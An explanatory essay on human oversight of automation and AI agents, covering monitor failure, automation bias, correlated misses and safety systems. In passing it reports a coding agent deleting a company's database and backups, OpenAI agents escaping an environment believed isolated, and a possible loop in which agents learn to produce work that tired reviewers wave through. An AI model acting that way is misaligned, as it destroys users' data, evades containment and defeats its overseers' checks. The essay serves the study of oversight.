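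*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance for industrial plants from nine government agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It warns of models that drift over time and of AI bypassing safety processes. It ends by stressing human decision-making, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. The guidance isn't binding, so it can't require plants to test their operators.

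### The case for keeping a person

Designers can automate a response only to failures they have thought of. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this limit is especially severe for AI agents. An agent is useful because it can work out its own steps, so nobody can list all its possible actions and failures beforehand. They conclude that a person has to judge what the agent does while it is running.

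People may also have information that the system lacks. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He was right; the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

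Petrov's case is famous because it ended well, but people can also override a machine that is correct. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. Kahn and colleagues use Aegis as their example of harm from bias against automation. An operator who can overrule the system will sometimes make the outcome worse, so a fair assessment has to count those cases too.

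A third argument is that somebody must be responsible for what a machine does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed this argument in 2018 in an account of "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, extend the idea to AI in general. They would let AI handle routine, low-risk tasks alone, require supervision for moderate risks and leave high-risk decisions to people. A person who understands the system and can intervene can then be held responsible for the result.

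The responsible person doesn't have to be the operator, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it, and that person may be a designer. Liu and Xu also accept that people can remain accountable without constant control by an operator. An engineer who chose a shutdown limit, or a manager who approved the system, can answer for that decision without having to notice a failure as it happens. The argument supports keeping people responsible for machines, but it is a poor reason to make someone monitor them.

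### The case against relying on one

The main evidence against relying on operators comes from monitoring experiments, which show that people often miss failures in automation that usually works. Designers can't make the automation fail more often to keep operators alert. Johannes Walter of the ZEW research institute, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once someone is overseeing the AI.

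Using the system may also erode the skill needed to check it. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of their evidence is indirect, such as developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Gaube and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a study of Polish colonoscopy clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

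In other cases, training can't help much because people have too little time to react. The operator in Tempe had 0.2 seconds after the alert, and the coding agent that deleted a company's database and backups took about nine seconds.

When responsibility is poorly placed, an operator can be blamed for the failure of a system they only partly controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such an operator, who protects the technology and its maker the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable.

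The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's description. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. But by the NTSB's account, paying attention would probably have helped, so she was not blamed for failing to do something impossible. The British Post Office scandal is a clearer case of misplaced blame. Kahn and colleagues report that a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran post offices. Many of them had noticed and reported unexplained shortfalls, but the Post Office believed the software.

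### When two safeguards miss the same failure

Designers often justify an imperfect monitor by adding a person, or an imperfect person by adding a monitor. The value of the pair depends on whether they miss the same failures:

share both miss = share the monitor misses × share of those that the person also misses

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of failures and the person misses 30%. If the person also misses 30% of the failures that the monitor misses, 3% of all failures go undetected. But if the person relies on the monitor and overlooks 90% of what it misses, 9% go undetected.

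| Arrangement | Monitor misses | Person misses, out of those | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | No monitor | 30% | 30% |
| Person checks independently | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Person relies on the monitor | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Person relies on a better monitor | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Out of 1,000 failures, an independent person catches 70 that the monitor missed, while a person who relies on the monitor catches 10. The monitor is still worth having, since a person alone would miss 300. In the last row, halving the monitor's misses makes the pair worse if it leads an independent person to rely on the monitor, because the share of failures both miss rises from 3% to 4.5%.

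Testing a person on all failures together can hide how often they miss the ones that the monitor also misses. If the monitor misses 10% of failures, and the person misses 90% of those and 23% of the rest, the person misses about 30% overall. A designer who multiplied that 30% by the monitor's 10% would expect both to miss 3% of failures, when the true figure is 9%. To measure this correctly, the designer has to test people on failures that the monitor missed, with the monitor running as usual.

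Even people who don't rely on the monitor can miss the same failures it does, for example when fog hides an obstacle from both the camera and the driver. An attacker may choose an attack because it gets past both the monitor and the person. Two people can also miss the same errors, and a second checker who already knows the first one's answer adds much less protection than an independent checker would. For remote biometric identification, which matches faces or other features from a distance, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

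### Safeguards that don't wait for a person

If a monitor only raises an alert, someone still has to decide whether to act, as OpenAI found after its on-call staff let the flagged agents keep running in June. Having the monitor stop the system automatically avoids this, but then false alarms stop it too. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking for this reason.

Chemical plants usually have a safety system separate from the one that runs the process, with its own sensors, logic and valves. When it detects a dangerous condition, it brings the plant to a safe state, for example by closing a valve. Suppose the tank with the false level reading, which was going to overflow at 11:40, also had a float switch at 2.9 metres wired directly to the inlet valve. The water would reach the switch at 11:30, and the valve would close even if everyone in the control room believed the false reading.

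The float switch can fail silently as well, so staff have to test it. If they repair any fault they find,

chance it is broken when needed ≈ failures per year × years between tests / 2

A switch that fails on average once in 50 years and is tested every year will be broken about 1% of the time. If it is tested only every five years, that rises to 5%. Engineers who assess a plant's safeguards commonly assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, so they can rely much more on a well-tested switch than on a person.

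A safety system is independent only if it is also protected from attackers. In the Triton case, intruders got into the safety system itself. Some systems also have no safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its automation has to keep flying or hand over to a pilot. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic AI at once, but it then needs doctors who can still do the work unaided.

Limits on where a system may operate, or what it may do, prevent some failures from causing harm. Mercedes restricted its Level 3 system to certain roads. Mitchell and colleagues propose written limits on what an AI agent may do without approval. If the coding agent's account had lacked permission to delete backups, the company could have restored its database whether or not anyone was watching. Something other than the agent has to enforce such limits, and they have to be tested, because OpenAI's agents escaped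 from an environment the company believed was isolated.

These safeguards suit failures that happen fast or that people can specify in advance. A person is more useful when there is time to investigate and independent evidence to consult, and unforeseen problems are also most likely to need judgment under those conditions. If a design relies on an operator to catch a failure within seconds, its safety case depends on the kind of task people have done worst at.

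### Measuring detection in service

Green proposed that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that people can carry out the oversight it plans. Article 14 does not require such evidence. But someone who detects problems in a test before launch may miss them after approving the same agent's work for six months, so organisations also need to measure how well people detect problems during ordinary use.

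Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, much as airport software inserts fake weapons into images of bags. A reviewer who misses them could take a break, change tasks or retrain. They also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review and how often they reject the agent's work.

Rejection rates alone can mislead. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10% of its actions and the reviewer catches 70% of them, without rejecting any good work. The reviewer then rejects 7 actions in every 100. A fall to 3.5 has at least two possible explanations:

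| What changed | Actions rejected per 100 | Mistakes that get through per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 3 |
| The agent's error rate halves to 5% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| The reviewer's detection rate halves to 35% | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Planted errors would distinguish an alert reviewer from one whose attention had slipped. Out of 50, the first would catch about 35 and the second 17 or 18. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Employers could use the results to judge performance, and workers who know this may start aiming for a good score.

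### Which of the 2026 proposals have been tested?

The framework by Gaube and colleagues divides oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct a single AI report as it appears, a developer might look for drift across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the model. The layers are useful because a gradual decline may be visible only across many reports, so a radiologist checking them one at a time could miss it however vigilant they are.

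The framework also gives three conditions for successful monitoring: the overseer has the right information, can detect the relevant cues in it and interprets them correctly. For intervention, the overseer must also be able to act, and a useful action must be available. A template turns these conditions into questions for an organisation to answer about its own system.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, applying it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. So the template can help people find gaps in a plan, but the paper reports no measurements of whether overseers using such a plan caught more failures.

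Work in other settings supports some of the proposals by Mitchell and colleagues, including breaks, planted errors and making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Two others are new and untested. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. This check is meant to detect a feedback loop in which developers train agents on approvals from tired reviewers, and the agents learn to produce work that such reviewers approve. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and calls for experiments on all its proposals.

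Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An organisation that chooses its oversight tools by user satisfaction may therefore reject the most effective ones.
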